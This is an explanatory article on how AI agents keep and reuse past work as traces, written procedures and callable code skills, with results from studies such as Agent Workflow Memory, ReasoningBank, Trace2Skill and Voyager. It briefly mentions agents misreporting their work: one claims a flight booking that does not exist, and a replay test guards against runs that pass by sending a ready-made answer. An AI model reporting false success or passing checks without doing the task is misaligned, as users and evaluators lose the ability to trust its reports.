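# How AI agents store and reuse what they have solved, and whether it saves work later

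## What an agent can carry over from one run to the next

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. People give agents jobs such as fixing a bug, filling in a web form or finding a figure in a company's records, and many of these jobs come back a week or a month later in nearly the same form. After finishing a job, an agent can keep a record of the work, a set of written instructions or a piece of code to use on similar jobs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts research papers on the subject from April 2023, though the basic idea goes back to robot planning in the early 1970s. Reusing this material may make later jobs take less work or turn out more reliably, but neither is guaranteed, and writing, storing and looking up the material also takes work.

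### The loop and the record it leaves

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and memory and carries out the actions specified in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness combines its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt for the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user without another tool call.

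A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to end. Each action within it is a step, and the trace is the full record of observations, reasoning, actions and outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome from what the agent says about it. For example, an agent can end a run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. This matters for reusing traces because a confident last message is weak evidence that the agent solved the task. Anthropic also points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. By that reasoning, the same model with a store of old solutions in its harness is a different agent, which may do better or worse.

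An agent's prompt gets longer with every step. Its length is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens (small chunks of text) a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, which can fill the window. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter version so that the work can continue.

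### Why the next run starts from nothing

Bolin explains that even within a single run, Codex keeps its requests stateless, which means the harness sends the conversation again with each call instead of relying on the server to store it. The agent's memory of its earlier steps is text that the harness keeps supplying. When a new run begins, the harness builds a new prompt without that text. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same however many tasks it works through.

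By default, an agent learns nothing from its own work. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the routines an agent works out are in its transcripts, and they are lost when systems discard those transcripts at the end of the session.

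Some results of a run, such as file edits, remain after it ends. But an edited file may show very little of how the agent arrived at it, and a logged trace doesn't help unless an agent reads it in a later run.

An agent can carry experience over in the model's weights or in stored notes. To put it in the weights, developers train the model further on traces of successful runs, so that it tends to act the same way without a reminder. Badhe and colleagues object that the routines agents need depend on particular tools and company conventions, which change faster than developers retrain models. Zhou and colleagues add that knowledge in the weights is opaque, which makes a bad habit hard to find and remove. The distinction between weights and stored memory is not always clear. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, list designs such as MemoryLLM and Titans, in which a dedicated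 memory component inside the model keeps updating while the model is in use. Researchers have also directly compared training with stored notes on recurring tasks.

The other place to store information is outside the model, in files or a database that the harness can read. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives the model a directory where it can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Each stored item is an entry, and all the entries an agent can draw on make up its library. People can read an entry, correct it, copy it to another agent or delete it without changing the model's weights. But text in a library has no effect until the harness puts it in the model's context window, where it takes up space.

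### One task and three kinds of entry

Suppose that in early April a shop owner asks an agent to total last month's refunded orders from the shop's admin site. The agent has never used the site, and the run takes 24 steps. It uses the first 10 looking in the wrong places, first under Payments, then under Customers, then in a sales report that leaves refunds out. In the other 14, it opens the order list, filters it by status and date, goes through the pages of results and adds up the amounts. In May the owner will want the figure for April.

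The simplest thing to keep is the trace itself. Nobody has to write anything, and no detail gets lost. But in the May run, the agent has to read all 24 steps, including the wrong turns, work out which of them mattered, and notice that the dates need changing.

A written procedure is stored text that tells the agent how to do a kind of task. Here it might be four or five lines long: open the order list, set these filters, add up every page. Turning traces into shorter entries like this is called distilling. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent can skip the wrong menus, but it still takes the 14 useful steps one at a time, with a call to the model for each. These calls are slow, but they let the agent use judgement. If someone has renamed a button, the agent will often see what to click instead.

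A callable skill is stored code that carries out several steps when the agent calls it. For the refund task, it could be a function that takes a year and a month, works through the order list and returns the total, replacing 14 steps with one. But the code cannot use judgement when something changes, so a renamed button may break it. Zhou and colleagues note that code also needs ordinary software upkeep, such as managing versions, tests and dependencies.

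Much of the literature uses "skill" for both written procedures and code. Jiang and colleagues formally define a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which tests whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. The policy π maps what the agent has observed to its next action, and may be instructions in English, a program or a mixture. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded. R is the interface: the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns. In the refund case, C would hold for requests for refund totals from this shop, and T would hold once the agent had counted the last page of results. A raw trace has no such parts, and both Jiang and colleagues and Badhe and colleagues distinguish stored episodes from skills. An agent can still imitate a trace, so traces also belong in a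 library.

How much could any of this save? Yang and colleagues approximate the cost of a run as

Cost ≈ α·N + tools + memory + retries,

where N is the number of tokens the model generates, α is the cost per token, and each of the other terms counts only if the agent incurs it. Stored entries can shrink N and the retries, but they add to the memory term. There is also the growing prompt. Suppose every step in the refund run adds one equal piece of text to the history. By its 24th choice of action the model has gone over 0 + 1 + … + 23 = 276 pieces in total; with 14 steps the sum is 91. Cutting 10 steps out of 24 would then remove about two thirds of the rereading. In practice the gain is smaller, because providers cache the part of the prompt that hasn't changed, and Bolin says that successful caching makes the cost of running the model grow in proportion to the conversation's length, where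 otherwise it would grow with the square.

### The SKILL.md folder

One common container for such entries is a folder format from Anthropic. The company introduced it in October 2025 with Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and turned it into an open standard on 18 December of that year. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the only thing the folder must contain is a file named SKILL.md. Three further folders are optional: `scripts/` for code, `references/` for documents the agent can consult, and `assets/` for templates and data files. The refund entry, still invented, might look like this:

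```
refund-report/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── refund_total.py
└── references/
    └── march-trace.md
```

SKILL.md opens with a short header, which must give a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters, using only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and has to match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Below the header come the instructions, in whatever form the writer likes:

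```
---
name: refund-report
description: Totals one month's refunded orders from the
  shop's admin site. Use when the user asks for refund
  totals or a monthly refund report.
---
1. Open Orders (not Payments or Customers).
2. Set the status filter to "Refunded".
3. Set the dates to the first and last day of the month.
4. Add up the amounts on every page of results.
To do this in one call, run scripts/refund_total.py
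with the year and month.
```

One folder can thus hold all three kinds of entry: the procedure in SKILL.md, the callable skill in `scripts/` and the trace in `references/`.

The layout exists mainly to save room in the context window. When the agent starts up, the harness loads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens apiece. If a skill seems relevant, the model reads its full SKILL.md, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. It opens the other files only if the task requires them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms that includes a script to extract the form fields. The model can run the script without loading either it or the PDF into the context window. Even so, a library of 200 skills would take up about 20,000 tokens before any work began.

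Other products have adopted the format. Awesome Copilot's *Agent Skills* documents much the same folder for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The standard's validator checks only the header and the naming rules, so a folder that sends the agent to the wrong menu would pass. The format also doesn't specify who writes the entry. Anthropic introduced skills largely as a way for people to pass on what they know, but it also advised users to have the model write down its own successful approaches and common mistakes. It hoped that agents would later create and evaluate skills by themselves.

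### Older programs that kept their solutions

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes an early system similar to the refund folder. The program, STRIPS, planned the movements of a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. It described each action by the facts that had to hold beforehand and the facts the action would add or delete, then searched for a sequence of actions that led to the goal. The 1972 version also kept the plans it found. It first replaced the particular boxes and doors in a plan with parameters, so that a plan for pushing BOX1 to BOX2 would work for other pairs too. Replacing "March" with "the month" in the refund procedure does the same thing. STRIPS then stored the plan in a triangular table showing which facts each action needed and which earlier action had supplied them. Using the table, it could extract all or a useful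 part of the plan and treat that as a single action whenever its effects would serve a new goal.

Fikes and colleagues ran a sequence of five problems with and without stored plans. With stored plans, total time fell from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds on the second problem, and from 14:09 to 4:37 on the fourth. The third barely changed, from 7:03 to 6:34. The fifth needed an 11-step plan, which STRIPS found in 9:13 with its stored plans and could not find without them. These times include the work of generalizing each new plan. But the researchers designed the problems to show the method off, so the results are weak evidence of how much time a robot would have saved on ordinary errands. The researchers also warned that a system that never discards old plans risks "being swamped", and suggested removing the ones it rarely used, though they had not tried this. Later work found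 that learned rules can slow a problem-solver down.

Soar, a general problem-solving program from the 1980s that is still in use, stores much smaller pieces. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it reaches an impasse, sets a subgoal and reasons its way to a result. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* explains that a process called chunking then creates a new rule that summarizes this reasoning. The next time a similar situation comes up, the rule produces the result directly, without an impasse. Soar creates a rule after a single success, which may be too soon. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) reports that researchers who wanted to model human learning closely had to change Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

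Case-based reasoning stores whole past problems with their solutions. Given a new problem, the program looks for the most similar old case and adapts its solution, roughly as an agent does with a stored trace. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) includes a chart of planning systems in which CHEF, a case-based planner, appears near PRIAR, a plan-reuse system.

Unlike today's agents, STRIPS could prove whether the conditions for a stored plan held in its model of the rooms, because that model consisted of logical statements. Jiang and colleagues note that skills for language models work from observations in ordinary language instead. An agent with the refund folder has to judge whether a two-sentence description matches the shop owner's request. It may pass over an entry that would have helped or follow one that doesn't fit.

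### The order of the job

Building such a system means doing seven things: write, check, store, find, use, measure and maintain. For the refund report, someone (perhaps the agent itself) writes the entry from the March trace. A check might run it on a month whose total the shop's accountant has already worked out. The entry then goes into the library, and in May the agent has to find it among the others and use it. To measure the benefit, the builder needs to know how much work the May run would have taken without the entry. The entry needs maintenance when the site's menus change, or when somebody notices that the totals were wrong all along. Surveys divide the work differently. Jiang and colleagues also count seven stages, but theirs loop back to earlier ones. An entry that performs badly goes back for more practice, and a failure in use can show that the library needs an entry nobody has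 written yet.

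## Writing a procedure from a finished run

To turn the 24-step trace of the March refund run into a procedure, the writer has to decide whether the run succeeded, divide the trace into sub-tasks, replace specific details with placeholders, state when the procedure applies and add lessons from failed runs. In most of the systems below, the model that did the tasks also writes the procedures.

### Deciding whether the run succeeded

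A procedure copied from a run that got the wrong answer will repeat the mistake. The most dependable way to tell whether a run succeeded is an automatic checker, such as software tests. ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulated home described in text, returns a 1 for success or a 0 for failure at the end of each run. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) relies on scores like these and lists this reliance as a limitation, because real jobs often don't provide them.

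The refund report has no such checker, so the next option is to ask a model. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) gives a judge model the user's request, the agent's actions, the final web page and the agent's answer, and asks for "success" or "failure". If the user wanted information, the answer must contain it and the agent's actions must have been enough to find it. For example, an agent that lists a shop's top-searched items without sorting them by number of searches has probably failed. If the user wanted something changed on the site, the judge ignores the agent's answer and checks its actions and the final page. On shopping tasks with known outcomes, the judge was right 72.7% of the time.

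A judge reading the March trace would see that the agent filtered the orders and went through every page, but might miss an error in the addition. The shop owner could catch one by comparing the total with the accountant's figure. This takes a person's time, but checking one run carefully may be worthwhile for a report that is needed every month.

The harm from wrong labels depends on how the system uses them. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 50% to 100%, and found similar results between 70% and 90%, with the best at 100%. Their system writes lessons from failed runs as well as successful ones. A system that keeps only successes will write instructions from every failed run that is wrongly labelled a success. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Agent Workflow Memory* that incorrect runs can produce incorrect procedures that make the agent worse. Even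 a correct success label shows only that the run worked, so the finished procedure needs separate tests.

### From 24 steps to a short procedure

In the invented refund run, the first 10 steps went to the wrong menus. The other 14 fall into three sub-tasks: open the order list and filter it (six steps), read each page of results (six steps), and add up and report the amounts (two steps). Splitting the run this way lets the agent reuse its parts in other tasks. The owner may never ask for March's refunds again, but filtering the order list will also help with a question about cancelled orders. Wang and colleagues make the same argument with the request "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address". Few people will repeat that exact request, but many others also involve searching for a product on Amazon.

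The writer then puts slots in place of the details that will change between runs. "March" becomes {month}, and the two dates in the filter become {first-day} and {last-day}. The writer also removes the number of result pages, since April may have more, but keeps "Refunded" because it defines the task. A single trace doesn't show which details will vary, so the writer has to guess or wait for a second run. Models sometimes get this wrong. Wang and colleagues print a workflow that replaces the name of a code repository with {RepositoryName} but keeps 311 as the number of the link to click. That number identifies an element on one version of the page, so the workflow would misdirect an agent if the numbering changed.

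The procedure also needs a description of when to use it and what must be true beforehand. For this shop, it covers one calendar month and only works if the agent can log in and see the orders. It doesn't cover refunds broken down by product.

Finally, the procedure records mistakes. The successful run includes some, because the agent opened the wrong menus. Suppose the owner then asks for February's figure, and the agent adds up only the first page of results. After that failed run, the procedure can include a warning about the mistake and a way to check for it, since the site shows the number of matching orders above the list. The resulting procedure, still an invented example, replaces the four-line version in the refund folder. Its headings follow a skill-writing prompt used in *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

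```
---
name: refund-report
description: Totals one month's refunded orders from the
  shop's admin site. Use when the user asks for refund
  totals or a monthly refund report.
---
USE WHEN
- The user wants the total for one calendar month.
- Do not use for refunds by product or by customer.
```

BEFORE STARTING
- Log in with an account that can see Orders.
- Work out {first-day} and {last-day} from {month}, {year}.

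STEPS
1. Open Orders.
2. Set the status filter to "Refunded".
3. Set the dates to {first-day} and {last-day}.
4. Add up the amounts on every page of results.
5. Report the total and the number of orders.

MISTAKES TO AVOID
- Payments and Customers do not list refunded orders.
- The sales report leaves refunds out.
- The first page of results is not the whole list.

VERIFY
- The number of orders added up equals the number shown
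  above the list.
```

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that when an agent reuses stored text of any kind, a model still decides each step.

### Workflows from successful runs

Agent Workflow Memory automated this kind of writing in 2024, and later systems use it as a baseline. After each task, a judge model labels the outcome. If the label is "success", a model extracts workflows from the trace and adds them to the prompt for later tasks on the same website. Each workflow has a description of its purpose and a series of steps, which record the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to look for sub-routines that many tasks would share, each at least two steps long, and to use descriptive names for details that vary between tasks. New workflows can build on old ones. On a map site,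 the agent first learned a workflow for finding a place by its name, then used it as the start of another for finding the place's zip code.

The main test was WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites. With GPT-4, the agent solved 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best earlier agent that used no hand-written help. It also solved slightly more than a system with 14 workflows written by people, which solved 33.0%. Its runs averaged 5.9 steps, compared with 7.9 for a weaker version of BrowserGym that solved only 15.0% of the tasks. The comparison doesn't include a step count for the version that solved 23.5%.

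Many WebArena tasks use the same template with different names or dates filled in, which favours an agent that remembers an earlier one. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their agent on a subset with only one task from each template. It still solved 33.2%, against 20.5% for the weaker BrowserGym agent. So the workflows helped with related tasks as well as near-copies.

On Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores each step on recorded websites, workflows made the agent better at picking the right page element but slightly worse at choosing what to do with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes followed workflows too closely because it had trouble telling when to depart from them.

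### Lessons from failed runs

ReasoningBank stores more general advice. After each run, the agent's own model judges the outcome and writes up to three short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The items explain why a successful approach worked, or what caused a failure and how to prevent it. Ouyang and colleagues tell the model not to tie them to particular websites or requests. The system adds the items to its store and never removes any. For a new task, it finds the most similar past task and puts that task's items in the prompt. The agent must then discuss at each step whether to use them.

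Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, excluding its map site, using three models from 2025. They also ran Agent Workflow Memory and Synapse, which gives the model whole traces of successful runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average number of steps.

| Model | No stored entries | Whole traces (Synapse) | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
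| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5%, 9.7 steps | 42.1%, 9.2 steps | 44.1%, 9.0 steps | 48.8%, 8.3 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7%, 8.8 steps | 47.7%, 8.5 steps | 47.6%, 8.7 steps | 53.9%, 7.4 steps |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7%, 8.0 steps | 42.6%, 7.9 steps | 40.8%, 8.9 steps | 46.3%, 7.3 steps |

Agent Workflow Memory had added 12 points to the best earlier result with GPT-4. In this later study it adds at most 3.6 points, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it does slightly worse than an agent with no stored entries. The two studies use different agents and baselines, so the newer models may not fully explain the drop. Still, these results give builders little reason to expect the 2024 gains from the same method today.

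ReasoningBank reduced the average number of steps per task by between 0.7 and 1.4. An average can fall because an agent gives up sooner on tasks it can't do, so Ouyang and colleagues measured successful and failed runs separately. On shopping tasks, successful runs shortened more, from 6.8 steps to 4.7, while failed runs went from 8.7 to 7.3. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, the share Gemini 2.5 Flash solved rose from 34.2% to 38.8%, and its average number of steps fell from 30.3 to 27.5.

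The number of steps doesn't include all the work, though. Every task also needs a call to the judge and another to write the items, and the items take up room in the prompt. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which presents another memory system, describes ReasoningBank's store as growing quickly and carrying "substantial token overhead".

Lessons from failed runs can improve results. On shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent solved 39.0% with no stored entries, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. But adding failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. That method extracts routines for the agent to imitate, so it has no obvious use for a routine that failed. In the refund procedure, February's mistake likewise belongs under the warnings, not among the steps.

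Another variation has the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing anything. Patterns that recur in the successful attempts are more likely to matter than those that appear once. This raised the single-attempt score on shopping tasks from 49.7% to 53.0%, but required five runs per task.

### One skill from many traces

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes one document from a large batch of traces, instead of adding separate notes to a library after every run. It starts with an existing skill, which may be a good one written by a person or a weak draft written by a model. An agent uses the skill to run a set of tasks, and each trace is labelled using the known correct answers. Many copies of the model then each read one trace and propose an edit to the skill. Further model calls merge up to 32 edits at a time, removing duplicates and resolving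 contradictions. Merging repeats until one combined edit remains, so 70 edits need two rounds. Edits proposed independently from many traces get priority over those proposed only once.

The copies that read failures can also open the files the agent produced, compare them with the correct answer and try out a fix. If they can't establish why a run failed, they propose nothing. Ni and colleagues compared their analyses with those of a single model call that saw only the log, on 33 failures that both had analysed. The two analyses clearly differed on the cause or the remedy in 18 cases and strongly agreed in four. When the log contained a parsing error, the single call attributed the failure to it 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the version that could inspect the files. In one case the single call invented three causes of failure for an output that was correct.

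The main experiment used 400 spreadsheet tasks, half for writing the skill and half for testing it. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, passed 27.7% of the test tasks with no skill and 48.3% with Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill. After Trace2Skill revised that skill using both successes and failures, the model passed 69.8%. The gain of 21.5 points is an average over three repetitions with a standard deviation of 9.5, so its exact size is uncertain. Edits from failures alone added 17.5 points, and edits from successes alone added 18.0. Much of the new advice was mundane, such as recalculating after writing a formula, reopening the file to check the cells, and deleting rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers don't shift.

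Merging also made the skill faster to write. Ni and colleagues used only failed runs to compare merging with editing the skill after each trace. Merging took about 3 minutes and gave a pass rate of 65.8%, while editing one trace at a time took about 60 minutes and gave 61.8%. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, one-at-a-time editing did slightly better on two of the three spreadsheet scores. These times cover writing the skill from existing traces. Ni and colleagues report how many tasks the agent passes afterwards, but not how many steps or tokens it uses.

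The single skill also scored higher than separate ReasoningBank-style lessons drawn from the same traces, 69.8% to 56.0%. The conditions favoured a single document, because every task involved a spreadsheet and the harness put the skill's main file in the prompt from the start. An agent that handles refunds, stock and customer emails for a shop would need several documents and a way to choose among them.

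Simply giving a strong model the traces and asking it for a skill worked much less well than Trace2Skill. Ni and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. Across four combinations of models, the average pass rate fell from 29.0% with the original spreadsheet skill to 23.3% with the revised one. Trace2Skill's edits based on failures reached 48.6%.

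### Keeping the trace or distilling it

Writing procedures would be unnecessary if agents did just as well with the traces. Memp compares the two. Fang and colleagues took correct traces from each benchmark's training set and gave the agent the most similar ones, a model-written script that summarized the procedure in general terms, or both. The table shows success and the average number of steps on ALFWorld's test tasks.

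| Model | No stored entries | Script | Whole traces | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.1%, 23.8 steps | 56.4%, 18.5 steps | 74.3%, 16.5 steps | 77.9%, 15.0 steps |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0%, 24.1 steps | 53.6%, 19.4 steps | 71.8%, 16.0 steps | 74.7%, 15.8 steps |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3%, 21.4 steps | 61.9%, 17.1 steps | 69.6%, 16.4 steps | 77.2%, 15.3 steps |

Fang and colleagues found that whole traces beat scripts on the test tasks by 8 to 18 points with all three models, yet they conclude that scripts generalize better to those tasks. On ALFWorld, combining traces and scripts did best in every case.

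On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips, stored entries made agents worse at meeting hard constraints, such as a budget. GPT-4o's score on these constraints fell from 12.9 to 8.3 with whole traces and to 5.5 with scripts, while Claude's fell from 33.1 to 29.6 with either form. GPT-4o's plans did become more sensible overall and took fewer steps. One possible reason for the lower scores is that an agent with a plan to copy focuses less on what is different about the new request.

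*Demystifying Agent Skills* supports distilling past runs over reusing their traces. Jiang, Huang and colleagues gave agents either cleaned-up traces of past runs, a SKILL.md file distilled from the same runs, or nothing. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they worked on command-line tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers chose tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and tested each trace or file on the same task it came from. This tests whether they help when the same task comes back, but not whether they would help with a different one.

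In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with cleaned traces and 59.1% with neither. Skills beat traces by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). The success rate was 2.8 points higher with skills than with neither, but the interval (−2.3 to 8.0) includes zero. This average gain is small partly because many of the skills were written mostly or entirely from failed runs. When all five source runs had succeeded, the success rate was 11 to 29 points higher with skills than with neither in all six combinations of agent and benchmark.

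Jiang, Huang and colleagues also had a model compare the traces. It judged that 65.7% of the skills had worked by giving the agent a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, and 4.5% by supplying a fact it lacked. Agents with cleaned traces ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, apparently because old explorations and dead ends distracted them, compared with 4.4% for agents with skills. But agents misapplied or ignored the skills in 10.0% of cases.

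One task was to speed up a web shop's checkout, which had to respond in under 800 milliseconds. The agent with cleaned traces fetched two pieces of data at the same time but waited for both before requesting a third, and its checkout took 915 milliseconds. The agent with the skill had advice to start each request as soon as the data it depends on has arrived. Its checkout took about 710 milliseconds and passed every test.

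On 83 tasks with complete records, agents with skills succeeded more often than agents with cleaned traces (69.6% against 64.8%) but used more tokens per task (about 522,000 against 426,000). The paper lists 556,000 tokens for a third group, but it labels that row "full prior traces" and elsewhere describes the group as having no stored experience. The saving compared with starting from nothing is therefore uncertain.

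Traces did better in one study and worse in the other because the traces and tasks differed. Fang and colleagues used correct traces from the benchmark, and the household tasks closely resemble each other. Jiang, Huang and colleagues used agents' own attempts at long technical jobs, which often included failures. A short, clean trace of nearly the same task is good to imitate, but a long one with many mistakes needs editing first. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on websites, whole traces and workflows performed about equally well.

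The detail lost in distilling matters most when an action must take an exact form, or when the writer couldn't tell which details would be important. Agents in ALFWorld waste many steps on actions the simulator doesn't allow, and a trace shows the ones it accepted. Fang and colleagues describe an egg-heating task in which a stored entry also included the egg's rough location, and using it saved 9 steps and 685 tokens. In the refund procedure, "add up the amounts" leaves out which column the agent read. The trace from March is worth keeping in the folder next to the procedure because it will show which orders and amounts went into the sum if the accountant's total differs from the agent's.

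### Mixing successful and failed runs

Jiang, Huang and colleagues wrote each skill from five runs and varied how many of those runs had failed. In all six combinations of agent and benchmark, agents did worse with a skill written from five failures than with no skill. Skills written from five successes worked best in four of the six combinations. In the other two, both with Codex, the best skill came from a mixture that included one or two failures. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without a skill, 75.5% with a skill from five successes, 78.1% with one from three successes and two failures, and 51.6% with one from five failures.

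This is compatible with ReasoningBank's gain from failed runs, because Ouyang and colleagues added failures to the successes they already had. Here the total stayed at five runs, so each failure replaced a success. For the refund report, February's failed run is worth including because the March run already shows how to do the job.

The writer also needs to know which runs failed. When Jiang, Huang and colleagues hid the success and failure labels for the mixture of three successes and two failures, Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 78.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini's from 74.6% to 40.0%. But the missing labels can't explain all of Gemini's drop. Its score fell by slightly more, from 79.2% to 42.3%, when all five runs were successes and there were no failures to mistake for them. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro, Gemini did better without labels for several mixtures. Variation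 between the written skills may explain some of this.

An agent can also use a later failure to improve an existing entry. Fang and colleagues compared three ways of updating a library during a series of tasks: add an entry for every run, add entries only for successful runs, or, when an entry has led to a failure, rewrite it using the failed trace. All three improved later performance, but rewriting did best. By the last group of tasks, it scored 0.7 points higher than the next-best method and took 14 fewer steps. In the refund case, the agent would use February's mistake to revise the existing procedure instead of writing a second one on the same subject.

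### Moving a procedure to another agent

Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested whether procedures remain useful after a change of agent software. They gave skills and cleaned traces from Codex runs to Gemini CLI, which has different tools and prompts the model differently. They present the results only as a chart, without giving success rates or drawing a conclusion in the text, so the study offers little evidence on this question.

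The evidence is firmer on changing the model while keeping the harness the same. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B revise the spreadsheet skill from its own traces, then gave the revision to the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The larger model's pass rate rose from 48.3% to 55.0%, compared with 69.8% when it used a revision from its own traces. Stronger models' runs also helped weaker models. Fang and colleagues gave entries written from GPT-4o's runs to the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, which then completed 5% more of its travel-planning tasks and took 1.6 fewer steps on average.

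But a procedure that helps one model can harm another. Anthropic's original spreadsheet skill raised the larger Qwen model's pass rate by 20.7 percentage points but lowered the smaller one's from 19.0% to 9.7%.

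## Turning a finished run into code the agent can call

A callable skill can save more work than a written procedure, because the agent no longer has to consult the model at every step.

### The refund report as a function

Here is the invented refund procedure as a Python function. The helpers, such as `open_menu` and `result_pages`, stand for the clicks and page reads in the March run.

```
def refund_total(year, month):
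    last_day = monthrange(year, month)[1]
    open_menu("Orders")
    set_filter("Status", "Refunded")
    set_dates(date(year, month, 1), date(year, month, last_day))
    amounts = [a for page in result_pages() for a in page.column("Amount")]
    assert len(amounts) == matching_orders()
    return sum(amounts), len(amounts)
```

The function takes only the year and month as parameters and works out the first and last day from them. It loops until there are no more result pages. The code also has to name the column it reads, a detail the written procedure left out. The `assert` line guards against February's mistake by stopping the function if it has read fewer amounts than there are matching orders.

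The writer could make the status a parameter too, so the function could also total cancelled orders. It would then be useful more often, but the agent would have one more value to get wrong.

In the May run, the browser still opens the order list, sets the filters and loads every page, which takes as long as before. The saving comes from the model making one decision instead of 14. The function also returns only two numbers, so the pages of orders never enter the prompt.

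However, the model can't step in partway through a code skill. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *WebXSkill*, call such skills "opaque to the agent". The agent can't see the separate steps, so it has trouble recovering when one fails. Their system therefore pairs each function with readable guidance on its steps.

### Voyager's library of Minecraft programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. GPT-4 first proposes a task that suits the agent's current skills and surroundings, then writes a JavaScript program to do it. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages and feedback from the game, such as that the agent needs two more planks. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four unsuccessful rounds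 it moves on to another task. The harness saves each successful program in a library with a description. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs, and new programs can call old ones.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also ran Voyager without its library. At first this made little difference. The agent made a wooden tool after 6 rounds of prompting with the library and 7 without, and a stone tool after 11 rounds with it and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the agent with the library made a diamond tool, in one of three trials.

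The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks. It needed 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library, compared with 26 to 36 without. AutoGPT, another agent, completed none of the tasks by itself, but completed three at least once with Voyager's library. Each figure comes from only three attempts, and the counts leave out the rounds Voyager spent building the library.

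### Redoing the task with the new function

Agent Skill Induction (ASI), introduced in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to websites and tests each function by repeating the task it came from. It starts with a run that a judge model has labelled a success, removes steps that caused errors, and shortens the reasoning at each step from about 88 tokens to 13. A model then writes one or more functions and rewrites the run to use them.

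In one example, an agent on a shop's admin site counted the reviews containing the word "satisfied". The model turned two clicks into `open_marketing_reviews()` and turned typing a word and clicking Search into `search_reviews(...)`. The original run ended by sending the user the answer "2". If the repeat run also sent a ready-made "2", it would look correct even if the functions had done nothing. ASI therefore cuts off everything after the last function call, replays what remains and has the agent finish the task itself. It keeps a function only if the judge accepts the new run, the run calls that function, and every function call changes the page. On the shopping site, ASI's programs passed this test only 15.6% of the time.

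With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASI solved 40.4% of WebArena's tasks in an average of 5.0 steps. The same agent with no stored entries solved 32.7% in 5.6 steps, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines as text, solved 36.3% in 5.9 steps.

Most of this advantage may come from testing the functions rather than from being able to call them. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared several versions on the shopping site. The agent's success rate was 32.6% with untested text workflows, 39.0% with the tested functions written as text in the prompt, and 40.1% when it could call the functions. The tested text also had cleaner boundaries between sub-tasks than the untested workflows, so testing may not explain the whole difference.

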